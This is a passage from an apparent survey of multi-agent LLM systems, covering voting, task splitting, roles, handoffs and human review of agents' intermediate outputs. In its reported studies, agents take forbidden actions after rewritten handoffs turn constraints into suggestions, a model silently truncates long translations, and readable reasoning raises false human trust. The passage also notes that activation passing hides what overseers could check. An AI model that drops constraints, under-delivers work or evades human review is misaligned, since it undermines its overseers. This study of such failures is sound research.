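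One perfect run is consistent with a predicted success rate of 99.9%, but a system that succeeds half the time could easily produce one too. Evidence on whether errors repeat is more useful. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong in both. This is a weak test because, at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, independent errors would produce only 0.01 such steps on average. Even if such steps were 100 times as common, the experiment would find none 37% of the time.

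Errors did repeat in the full run, which supplied more data. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong at only one or two steps. This happened at many more steps when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced the number. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them helped mainly by removing errors that clustered on particular steps.

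Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the wrong answers treated disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, as the top disk. They moved disk 13 onto that peg, whose top disk was actually disk 2. Some added disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if both the move and the new position match, so it counted these separately. If it had compared only the moves, the votes of both groups would have gone to the same wrong move. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples.

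### How far the result carries over

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers gave every agent the strategy, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk, so the agents didn't have to plan. Each step had exactly one right answer, so the system could count votes by checking whether answers were identical. The rules also determined where to divide the task. And because the researchers knew the right answer to every step, they could measure p before the run and use it to choose k. To do the same for an unfamiliar task, a developer has to build a set of correct answers first.

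The researchers acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle to isolate the ability to follow instructions over many steps. A developer with one agent that can write and run code would have no reason to split this task.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites MAKER as support for combining small steps with checks on each one, but calls the match with its own theory structural. The theory concerns checks that establish whether a claim is right, while voting only repeats a random process. In the puzzle, a few lines of code could check whether each move is legal, and would have rejected the wrong move at step 10,241 immediately. In the bridge report, code can redo the arithmetic but cannot check whether a worker read the right inspection record.

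Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose that on one hard step the model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The formula then gives the right answer a 31% chance of winning with k = 2 and 23% with k = 3, so more voting makes failure more likely. *DIANOIA* (2026), a study of how groups of agents combine their answers, describes the same effect for majority votes. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right on average may still be wrong most of the time on a few of them, and in a chain one such step is enough to ruin the result.

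Voting is harder to use on tasks with many acceptable answers. Two correct programs seldom have the same text, so votes for correct programs are split among different versions. *DIANOIA* reports that voting over five samples raised success by only 2.0 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and by 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions. Its own method instead scores candidates by running them. Yang and colleagues describe having a model read all the answers and pick the one most consistent with the rest. The answers then don't need identical wording, but the result depends on how well the model chooses in that extra call.

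Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, tried to apply voting to business tasks such as processing financial documents, routing customer requests and analysing contracts. They work at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software. Their system divides a task into small actions, runs each action on several different models, groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group. If the vote is close, it adds more runs, up to thirteen. They calculate that an error rate of 5% per action falls to about 0.1% with five voters, and they report 3.4 errors per million actions with the larger votes, a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability.

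Dividing the assumed 5% by the target of 3.4 per million, which gives the system its name, produces the same multiple. A tester would have to check almost 900,000 actions and find no errors to show by counting that a system meets that target. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Patel and colleagues justify by pointing to different random seeds and sampling temperatures. But different seeds do not help if every model misreads the same badly scanned page.

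Their definition of a small action requires its input to determine one correct output. Yet they list summarising among the actions the system can vote on, and a contract has many good summaries. Grouping answers by meaning handles differences in wording, but it could also group a sentence containing "40 tonnes" with an otherwise identical one containing "44 tonnes".

For the bridge report, this suggests splitting each section into two tasks. The load is a single number, so several agents can look it up independently and the system can compare their answers exactly and take a vote. The description of the bridge's condition has no single correct wording, so voting on it would achieve little. One agent can write it after the vote on the load.

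### Cuts made by people, by models and by code

A person who knows bridge reports can list the twenty figures in a few minutes and reuse the list for every later report of the same kind. Yang and colleagues describe a software system whose designers fixed the sequence of steps in advance as design, coding, code completion, review and testing. Such a list draws on the designers' knowledge of the field, which a model may lack.

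*Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) describes a model without that knowledge dividing up inspections of power lines. The model split a single area into several for no reason and assigned inspections of equipment that did not exist, so the workers spent their effort on redundant or impossible tasks. Repeating a worker's subtask does not correct such mistakes, because they are in the division itself. They require a check of the whole result.

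Models divide a task better when its structure is visible. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems made of two small sums and a final operation that combined them. When asked to plan first, the model produced the same three pieces as the reference division every time. It also got every final answer right when working in a single step, so the split did not improve accuracy, but it did make the intermediate results available for checking. The single-step outputs contained only 37% of the reference results, little more than the final answer, which is one of the three. Telling the model to write down both small sums might have closed most of that gap without a second agent.

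The MAKER paper also reports an experiment in which a model chose how to divide the task. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, with a rule for combining the results, and other agents voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to five levels deep, then solved the small problems and combined the answers, with further votes along the way. All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini. As the number of votes increased, accuracy rose to 100% for multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers. This shows that voting can help with dividing up a task as well as solving it, although multiplication has one exact result and well-known ways to break it up.

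When the material has a formal grammar, an ordinary program can do the splitting. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates database code from Oracle's dialect to PostgreSQL's. A parser, a program that recognises the grammar of the code, divided 116 files into 1,037 units and recorded which units refer to which. The system sent a language model only the 165 units that the parser could not read properly, and accepted a proposed dependency only if its name appeared in the source text. This added 496 dependencies to the 1,271 that the parser had found.

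The system keeps procedures that call each other in a circle as one unit, because none of them can come first. For the other units, the recorded dependencies determine the order of work and which units agents can translate at the same time. Cuts made this way are also easy to test, since a program can rejoin the pieces and compare the result with the original file. This test confirms only that no text went missing, so a pointless cut would pass.

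A well-chosen piece can still be too small to translate alone. In a separate experiment on 1,006 files, an earlier version of the migration process produced 623 translated scripts, of which 380 ran in PostgreSQL. It translated about 85% of the tables, but procedures, functions and indexes often failed when the model did not have the definitions of the tables they used. Each worker therefore needs the results its own piece depends on, which makes the handoff larger.

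### What the Oracle comparison measured

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports a larger comparison that could easily be mistaken for evidence in favour of splitting. The team took 1,000 pairs of Oracle code and human-written PostgreSQL translations and divided the Oracle code into 1,448 tasks. Their full system produced 125 translations with exactly the same structure as the human version, 45% more than the 86 from a cheap model working alone.

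But both systems received the code already split. The full system differed by sending simple pieces to fixed translation rules, harder ones to the cheap model and the hardest to a stronger model, so the comparison measures the value of choosing among methods. The rules alone matched the human translation in 112 cases, and the full system used them in 72 of those. Much of the full system's lead may come from the rules.

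A second run came closer to testing the effect of splitting. The cheap model received each file whole, with the same prompts and repair procedure. It produced 99 exact matches, against 86 with split files. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208), but it doesn't support splitting. Other measures favored splitting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity to the human translation was 0.674 with split files and 0.520 with whole ones, though nearly all of that drop came from 240 unnamed blocks of code. The whole-file run also used 1.37 times as many tokens, and in 97 files its translation used an object before creating it.

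Even these results do not isolate the effect of splitting. In the whole-file run, Grynets and colleagues removed the split, the ordering of pieces by dependency and the repair of individual objects together, and they concede that the run cannot separate the effects. The missing order seems to explain the 97 files that used an object too early, but a developer could state that order in a single agent's instructions without dividing the work. Code with a matching structure can still behave incorrectly, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

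Another test by the same team suggests that pieces can be too large. When gpt-4.1-nano received 1,802 files whole, it often shortened the long ones. For about 69 files whose reference translation exceeded 5 kilobytes, it wrote less than 35% of the expected text. One output was 269 bytes, compared with almost 60,000 in the reference, and included a note that a complete conversion would need thorough rewriting. The output limit did not cause the omissions, because the model never reached it. The short answers had fewer syntax errors than those of an earlier system that worked on chunks, because they contained less code to get wrong. Checking only whether the code parsed would therefore have favored the larger pieces.

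In their paper on the dependency-aware framework, Grynets and colleagues proposed a cleaner experiment but had not yet run it when they published. It would compare one agent with the whole task, a fixed split, a split that follows the dependencies, and a split that also creates specialised agents during the run. Comparing the first two would show the effect of splitting the task, and the later comparisons would show the effects of following the dependencies and adding specialised agents.

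## Assigning roles and passing work between agents

After dividing the task, a developer has to decide what each agent will do and what it will receive from earlier agents. Giving an agent a role can change several things at once. A "checker" has different instructions from a "writer", but it may also have another tool, another base model, or a second chance to look at the work. When a team with roles does better than a single agent, any of these differences could be the reason.

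### Whether roles help in themselves

Two systems from 2023 made role-playing agents popular. ChatDev simulated a software company in which agents acted as chief executive, programmer and tester and worked through the stages of development in order. MetaGPT added product managers and architects, who had to write standard documents, such as requirements lists and system designs, before any agent wrote code. Barrak (2025) points out in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that researchers often judged only the final output of such systems, which does not show what each role contributed.

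In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a set of roles more directly. Their system turns written requirements for an underwater robot into a list of concepts, a small modelling language, a model of the robot in that language, and a state machine that describes how the robot's safety controller behaves. In each phase, one agent generates the output, another checks it, and a third records which requirement each part came from. Two phases also have a refactoring agent, which tidies the output's structure. If the result fails a final check, a repair agent corrects it. The baseline called only the generating agent, once per phase. The researchers ran both versions ten times on each of three language models.

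In the table, the first number is for the single agent and the second is for the team. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the output matches a handmade reference. Both missing and extra parts lower the score.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-max | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling language has valid syntax | 50% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 100% → 100% |
| Code builds a valid robot model | 0/10 → 10/10 | 0/10 → 4/10 | 0/10 → 0/10 |
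| Concepts, F1 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Classes in the modelling language, F1 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| State machine, F1 | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

The roles helped most with faults that a program can detect. Every single-agent run on Qwen3-max left out a mandatory line at the top of the file, and the team of agents restored it in most runs. The content of the outputs improved much less. Only three differences in content remained significant after a strict correction for making 15 comparisons. DeepSeek's state machines got better, while Qwen's state machines and the classes Claude wrote in the modelling language got slightly worse because the team tended to add too much.

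The experiment does not separate the effect of assigning roles from the effect of extra calls and retries. The single agent had one call per phase, while the team had several and could retry after a failed check. A fairer baseline would let one agent write the file, run the parser, read the error message and try again. That agent might also have found the missing line.

The team produced links from requirements to parts of the state machine, which are useful for checking. These matched the hand-made links exactly for all three models, although 27% of Claude's links led to a part that its state machine did not contain. The baseline produced no usable links, but no agent in it had that job, so the comparison does not show that a single agent couldn't have written them.

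Roles made no detectable difference in the debates that Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They compared teams that differed in only one respect and answered the same questions. Three teams with tools but no roles answered 47%, 51% and 48% of financial questions correctly. When the same teams had both tools and roles, they answered 49%, 47% and 44% correctly.

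Some of their other results seem to contradict this. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking several facts, one team of three agents answered 39% correctly without roles and 71% with them. But the same team with tools and no roles reached 74%. The role-based teams included agents such as an evidence reader and a retriever, so the improvement probably came from the evidence. Across HotpotQA and MuSiQue, giving the agents retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Developers can therefore expect a role to help more when it adds a new document, tool or test than when it only gives an agent a job title.

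### A planner, an executor and a critic

In Barrak's experiment, three agents work in turn on the same multiple-choice question. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the executor's answer and gives the final one. Despite the agents' names, none of them divides the question into parts, so the experiment tests roles and handoffs, not decomposition.

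The questions came from AGIEval (263 exam questions), PythonIO (127 on programming) and LogiQA (283 on logic). The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model, listed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the study description but as Claude Sonnet 4 in the results tables. Barrak tried eight combinations, each in two versions. The simple version passes the question and the current answer letter to the next agent. The structured version validates each agent's output, passes it on in a consistent format and records every stage. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, with the simple version first.

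| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 57.4 → 77.2 | 73.2 → 89.0 | 71.5 → 71.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 81.4 → 90.9 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 89.0 → 86.7 | 63.8 → 96.9 | 78.5 → 79.9 |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 89.0 → 89.7 | 61.4 → 97.6 | 79.6 → 79.5 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 91.3 → 90.5 | 99.2 → 98.4 | 82.8 → 83.4 |
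| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 87.1 → 92.4 | 71.7 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 83.8 |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 91.3 → 92.4 | 71.7 → 98.4 | 78.5 → 82.3 |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 91.6 → 93.5 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 85.2 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.7 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| Claude alone | 58.2 | 53.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemini alone | 92.4 | 99.2 | 84.5 |

(For the pipeline with two Gemini agents and a GPT-4o critic, the text of the paper gives 85.5% on LogiQA instead of the 82.3% in its table.)

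Barrak attributes the gains, which reach 36 percentage points on PythonIO, to the structured handoff. But much of the improvement appeared in the planner's answer, before any handoff. Claude got 46.5% of the PythonIO questions wrong when working alone and 3.9% wrong as a planner. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 30.7% to 11.0% in the same way, and three copies of GPT-4o finished with 89.0% right, the same share as the planner had right. A planner receives nothing from another agent, so its improvement probably came from a different prompt or a different way of extracting the answer letter from the output. Barrak did not test these separately.

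On AGIEval, the later agents seem to have helped. When GPT-4o was the planner, its first answers were right an average of 59.5% of the time across its two pipelines, while the final answers from three copies of GPT-4o were right 77.2% of the time. On LogiQA, the same three copies had 71.4% accuracy at both the start and the end.

A developer with access to Gemini would have had little reason to build any of these pipelines. Of the 24 structured results in the table, 17 are below Gemini alone, five equal it and two exceed it. Both better results came from three copies of Gemini, which answered three more questions correctly on AGIEval and two more on LogiQA. Barrak estimates that the structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines and took roughly eight to ten times as long.

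### Repair, harm and blame

The more reusable part of Barrak's study is its method for measuring how each agent changes the answer it receives. An agent repairs an answer if it replaces a wrong one with the right one, and harms it if it does the reverse. Barrak compares the executor's answer with the planner's, and the critic's with the executor's.

Claude had the highest repair rate as executor, 10.01%, with a harm rate of 0.25%. As critic, it repaired 3.04% and harmed 1.90%. GPT-4o repaired 2.28% as executor and 5.20% as critic, while Gemini repaired 1.27% as executor and 2.66% as critic. Barrak concludes that models have different aptitudes and recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. But an agent can only repair errors that reach it, and as executor Claude followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, in one of its three pipelines, whereas Gemini followed only Claude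 or another Gemini. The recommended pipeline matched Gemini alone on AGIEval and PythonIO and did slightly worse on LogiQA.

To compare agents fairly, a developer should divide repairs by the number of wrong answers received, and harms by the number of right ones. Let e be the share of answers that arrive wrong, r the probability that the agent repairs a wrong answer, and h the probability that it harms a right one. The agent improves the result only if

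e × r > (1 − e) × h.

A critic that improves a weak agent's output can make a strong agent's output worse. Suppose a critic repairs half of the wrong figures in the bridge reports and spoils 2% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 figures with a 5% error rate, it repairs 25 and spoils 19, a net gain of six. If a better model reduces the error rate to 2%, the same critic repairs 10 and spoils about 20, a net loss of about 10.

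Barrak also assigns blame for each wrong final answer. The critic is blamed if the executor was right, and the executor is blamed if it was wrong but the planner was right. The planner is blamed when all three agents were wrong. This includes questions that were too hard for every model, questions with a wrong answer key, and cases where the executor ignored a wrong planner and made its own mistake. The rule therefore identifies where a correct answer was lost, but it blames the planner by default when no agent had one. A finding that most failures originate with the planner would partly reflect this rule.

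All three measures require known answers, so they suit tests before deployment, when a developer is choosing which agents to keep. Tracing a failure in a live system requires other methods.

### What a handoff should contain

A worker that finds the load limit of the seventh bridge could pass on just "40 tonnes". A fuller handoff lets the next agent, or a person, use the figure correctly and test it:

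| Part | Example | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | Load limit of bridge 7, for one vehicle at a time | Confirm that this is the figure it needs |
| Constraints | Do not publish before the county engineer approves | Hold back the section until then |
| Evidence | Inspection record of 12 May, page 14, and the calculation | Open the page and repeat the calculation |
| Open doubts | The record marks the deck rating as provisional | Mention this in the text or order another search |
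| Result | 40, unit: tonnes | Have a program reject a missing unit or a negative number |

The evidence should identify a version as well as a place. Wei and colleagues link each requirement to the parts that depend on it and store a fingerprint with each link, which is a short code computed from the requirement's text. If somebody edits the requirement, the fingerprint no longer matches and a program can list the affected parts. The program's lists were exactly right in 180 simulated changes per model.

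Evidence passed between agents is useful only if the receiving agent checks it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. The receiving agent's instructions should therefore state what to do if the evidence is thin, such as returning the subtask.

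An agent can easily leave uncertainty out of its answer because the answer reads better without it. Passing on probabilities helped in Ao and colleagues' relays. The bridge worker can do something similar by reporting that one document gives 40 tonnes and another gives 44.

A reviewer can also hand work back to the agent that made the mistake. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) describes a system that writes exam questions for actuaries. When the verifier rejects a question, it reports whether the question is ambiguous, whether the answer conflicts with the source notes, and whether a necessary assumption is missing. The drafting agent receives the question with this report and has one attempt at a repair, which the verifier then checks. The verifier rejected more than three in five first drafts and still had objections to about 15% of questions after the repair. Because the verifier made both judgements,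 the drop in rejections does not prove that the questions got better. But an outsider can check the specific claims in such a report, unlike a vague comment such as "needs work".

Strict formats can cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of multi-agent methods, examined a system that first asks a model to list a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With a small Qwen model, format errors accounted for 22% of failures on one set of science questions, 53% on a general test and 57% on mathematics problems. The researchers chose this case because its results were unusually poor, so the rates are not typical. A developer should keep the format short, use a program to check each output, and ask the model again when an output doesn't comply.

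### Documents, messages and shared history

Agents can pass on a fixed document like the one above, a free-text message, or the whole history of the work so far. A fixed document is the easiest to test and compare, but it has no place for information its designer did not foresee. A free-text message can include any information, such as the fact that a bridge appears in the records under two names, but the agent writing it may also leave something out, and a program cannot easily detect the omission.

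Sharing the whole history avoids having to choose what to pass on. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used this point in 2025 to argue against splitting context among agents at all. It reasoned that every action rests on decisions the agent may never write down, and that agents that cannot see each other's work will make conflicting decisions. For example, one worker may report the bridge's limit for a single axle and another the limit for a whole vehicle, although both were told to find "the load limit". Cognition preferred one agent that works through the task in order and can see everything done so far. If a developer uses several agents, each should see the full record of the others' work.

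The argument is strongest for tasks with many small, connected choices, such as writing a program. In the bridge report, one line in the instructions can specify which limit to use, and the workers share few other decisions. But somebody has to foresee the conflict. A developer can run two or three workers first, compare their outputs, and add the missing decisions to the instructions before running the rest.

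A shared history also increases the amount of text agents have to read. If twenty agents work in sequence and each adds 2,000 tokens, the nineteen agents after the first read 38,000 tokens in total when each receives only its predecessor's output, and 380,000 when each receives everything written so far.

Long histories can weaken instructions too. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares instructions to do something with instructions to avoid something. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but followed instructions to do something 100% of the time throughout. The researchers suggest that a required phrase appears in every reply and so gives the model an example to copy, while an omission does not. Not every model tested showed this decline, but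 a developer who shares a long history should repeat the prohibitions near the end of it.

Sharing everything also does not ensure that agents use it. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents could see each other's previous answers and explanations from the second round on. Agents shared information poorly in only 29 of 3,211 failed debates, but in 494 (15%) they did not act on a useful correction that had appeared.

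Wei and colleagues combine the approaches. Agents within a phase share one conversation, and later phases receive the finished outputs of earlier ones. This suits tasks where choices depend closely on others in the same phase but not on those in other phases. A checker can also examine a few finished documents and consult the conversation behind any that looks wrong.

### How handoffs fail

The most widely used list of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of 2025. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. The first covers faults in the system's design, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another has told it. The third covers poor checking of the result.

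The developers of MAST derived the modes from records of failed runs. To test whether people would apply the labels consistently, three annotators independently labelled 15 records and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The developers then had a language model do the labelling. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, this labeller matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. If the accuracy is the same as the observed agreement, chance alone would produce agreement of about 74%, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most records. The kappa is therefore a better guide to the labeller's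 quality than the 94%.

*Ask Your Advisor* applies MAST to failed attempts at software repairs. Poor checking was common whether or not the agent consulted another model. When something other than the agent allocated the consultations, the agent also often ignored the advice, which was a new problem. This kind of failure cannot occur with a single agent, and systems with more messages will tend to show more of it. Other failures disappear when agents are separated. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets) do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

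Lists of faults drawn only from failed runs also do not show whether the same faults occur in successful runs, so Pitre and colleagues examined both. They ran 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and built their categories from the 3,211 wrong debates that lasted more than one round. A model summarised each debate and proposed labels, and the researchers used these to build a taxonomy of six broad types of failure. Three annotators then described the errors in 200 debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they found fitted one of its detailed labels.

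The researchers found a faulty way of reaching agreement in 83.4% of the wrong debates. They also found a failure to recover from an error in 94.9%, but this figure is less informative because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered from its error. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. But the agents stuck to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones.

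Some of this difference may come from the labelling, because the model that labelled the failed debates knew they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates did not know the outcome. For this reason, Pitre and colleagues advise interpreting only the large gaps. Their results also come from agents debating as peers in text, so they may not hold for pipelines or agents that work on shared files.

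A correct minority lost to a wrong majority in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven. The rate of recovery from a wrong first majority rose only from 19.5% to 22.1% with the larger team. A system that merges several opinions should therefore give the final agent the minority answers and their evidence, as well as the most popular answer.

### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

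A handoff can preserve every fact and still change what the next agent may do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests whether constraints that forbid an action until some condition holds survive a handoff. When the system passed the original record to the next agent, every constraint survived and no agent took a forbidden action. Fewer survived when the system rewrote the record in any of five general ways, although the underlying permissions had not changed.

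Some rewrites dropped the status of the constraint, the person responsible for it, or what to do if the condition failed. Others kept the words but turned a missing authorisation into an optional check, or an expired exception into a precedent for carrying on. In the bridge report, "do not publish before the county engineer approves" could become "the county engineer may wish to look at this section". A search for "engineer" would miss this change because the word appears in both versions.

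The worst results came from rewrites that left responsibility for the constraint to someone else. These made 76.7% of the constraints inactive, and the next agent took a forbidden action 60.8% of the time. The gap between the two figures suggests that the receiving agent sometimes avoids forbidden actions even when the constraint is inactive, so its own instructions offer some protection, though they don't replace an intact constraint.

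The perfect result with direct records suggests that a program should copy constraints word for word into their own field at each handoff, so that no agent has to rephrase them. An outsider can then compare each copy with the original to confirm that the constraint reached every agent. If a constraint concerns an action such as publishing or paying, the program that performs the action can also check the original record first.

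### Exchanging activations instead of text

Researchers have built systems in which one agent passes its activations directly to another instead of sending a written message. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model's network computes as it reads and writes, and that it uses to choose each token. The receiving agent continues from these numbers.

This can preserve information that a message would lose. A model that assigns a high probability to 40 tonnes and a lower one to 44 may write only "40", while its activations can reflect both possibilities. Tran and Kiela's argument about messages applies here, because the text is computed from the activations and so cannot contain more information about the answer than they do. The agents also save the time needed to write and read a message. The receiver must be able to use the sender's activations, which is easiest when both agents run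 on the same base model, but such agents are likely to make the same errors. Different models need an additional component that translates between them.

Passing activations between agents leaves no readable record of what was passed. A system can store the activations, note which agent produced them, and test whether changing them alters the final result. But an engineer cannot read them to judge whether the load limit is right, or see that a firm prohibition has turned into a suggestion. The developer could ask the sending agent to write a summary alongside the activations, but the receiving agent would not be working from it, so an engineer who checked the summary would not have checked what the receiver used.

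## Having people check the intermediate outputs

It is still uncertain whether people find more errors when they see an agent system's intermediate outputs than when they see only its final result. A controlled experiment would give two groups the same final results, some right and some wrong, and show only one group the plans, drafts and figures behind them. The researchers would record how many errors each group found, how many correct results it rejected, and how long it took.

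Each of the controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 does only part of this. They suggest that intermediate outputs help when they make the error visible and the person compares them with something else, such as the original request. But steps that look sensible can also raise people's trust in a result without helping them find its mistakes.

### A graph of the agent's steps

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a clean test of whether seeing intermediate outputs helps people check an agent's work. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed replayed runs in which an agent did office tasks, such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. In half the sessions, they saw the final output and a checklist of completed steps. In the other half, they could also open a graph of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs. They correctly judged that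 the task had failed in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

The benefit varied with the type of error:

| Error | Found without the graph | Found with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never reached their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent stored old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
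| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

In the first two tasks, the error was visible in the shape of the graph. One participant noticed that the book task had two branches where it needed three. In the CV task, the graph added little help, because the reviewer still had to ask whether the place existed.

The overall difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The statistical model implies that the graph multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 14, with a 95% interval from about 2 to more than 100. Every run contained an error, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and scores would also have risen if the graph had simply made people more suspicious. Wu and colleagues did not measure how long the review took, so the study doesn't show whether the graph made checking faster.

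Accuracy also varied with how people used the material. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. Some had confirmed that the expected entries were present without reading them. Those who compared sources, for example by reading the request alongside the output, were right in 6 of 10 sessions without the graph and 11 of 13 with it. People who compare sources may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison itself may not explain the whole difference.

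### Steps that persuade

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared showing people only a final answer with showing them an answer and the steps behind it. The steps were one model's reasoning, not the outputs of several agents. Each group had about 25 participants, who had finished high school. They judged answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

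| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers but just as many of the wrong ones. Suppose a reader with these rates judged 1,000 bridge figures, 50 of them wrong. The reader would catch about 23 errors with or without the reasoning, but seeing it would reduce the number of correct figures they questioned unnecessarily from about 380 to about 240. These rates might differ when only one answer in twenty is wrong.

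Palod and colleagues conclude that only explanations with arguments on both sides really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-percentage-point difference from the answer-only group could easily be chance.

Other studies also found that seeing an AI's reasoning makes people more likely to agree with it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked one crucial piece of information. They still agreed with it 81.3% of the time when they saw a brief version of its reasoning and 81.7% when they saw a long one, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed flaws in a model's reasoning often still expressed high trust in it.

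Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed how this happens with an agent that browses the web. Twelve employees of a technology company judged the agent's answers using three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Several who accepted a wrong answer said the process had looked reasonable. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants also took longest with the checklist, at almost nine minutes per question, compared with six and a half for the others.

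Listing assumptions on the checklist helps people catch a kind of error that a list of actions can easily hide. In an earlier study by the same team, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, it could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. A line such as "child's price estimated, not found" would have shown participants where to look.

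Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface based on these findings and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer, by 0.85 standard deviations.

Even when people can see the steps, the layout can affect how well they check them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for errors in solutions to mathematics problems. They found 73.5% of the errors with plain step-by-step text and 85.6% with an interactive graph. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with every layout, but the questions were too easy to reveal much difference.

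### What it takes to find an error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded in detail how reviewers miss errors, though they did not compare intermediate outputs with final ones. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests that came with the task.

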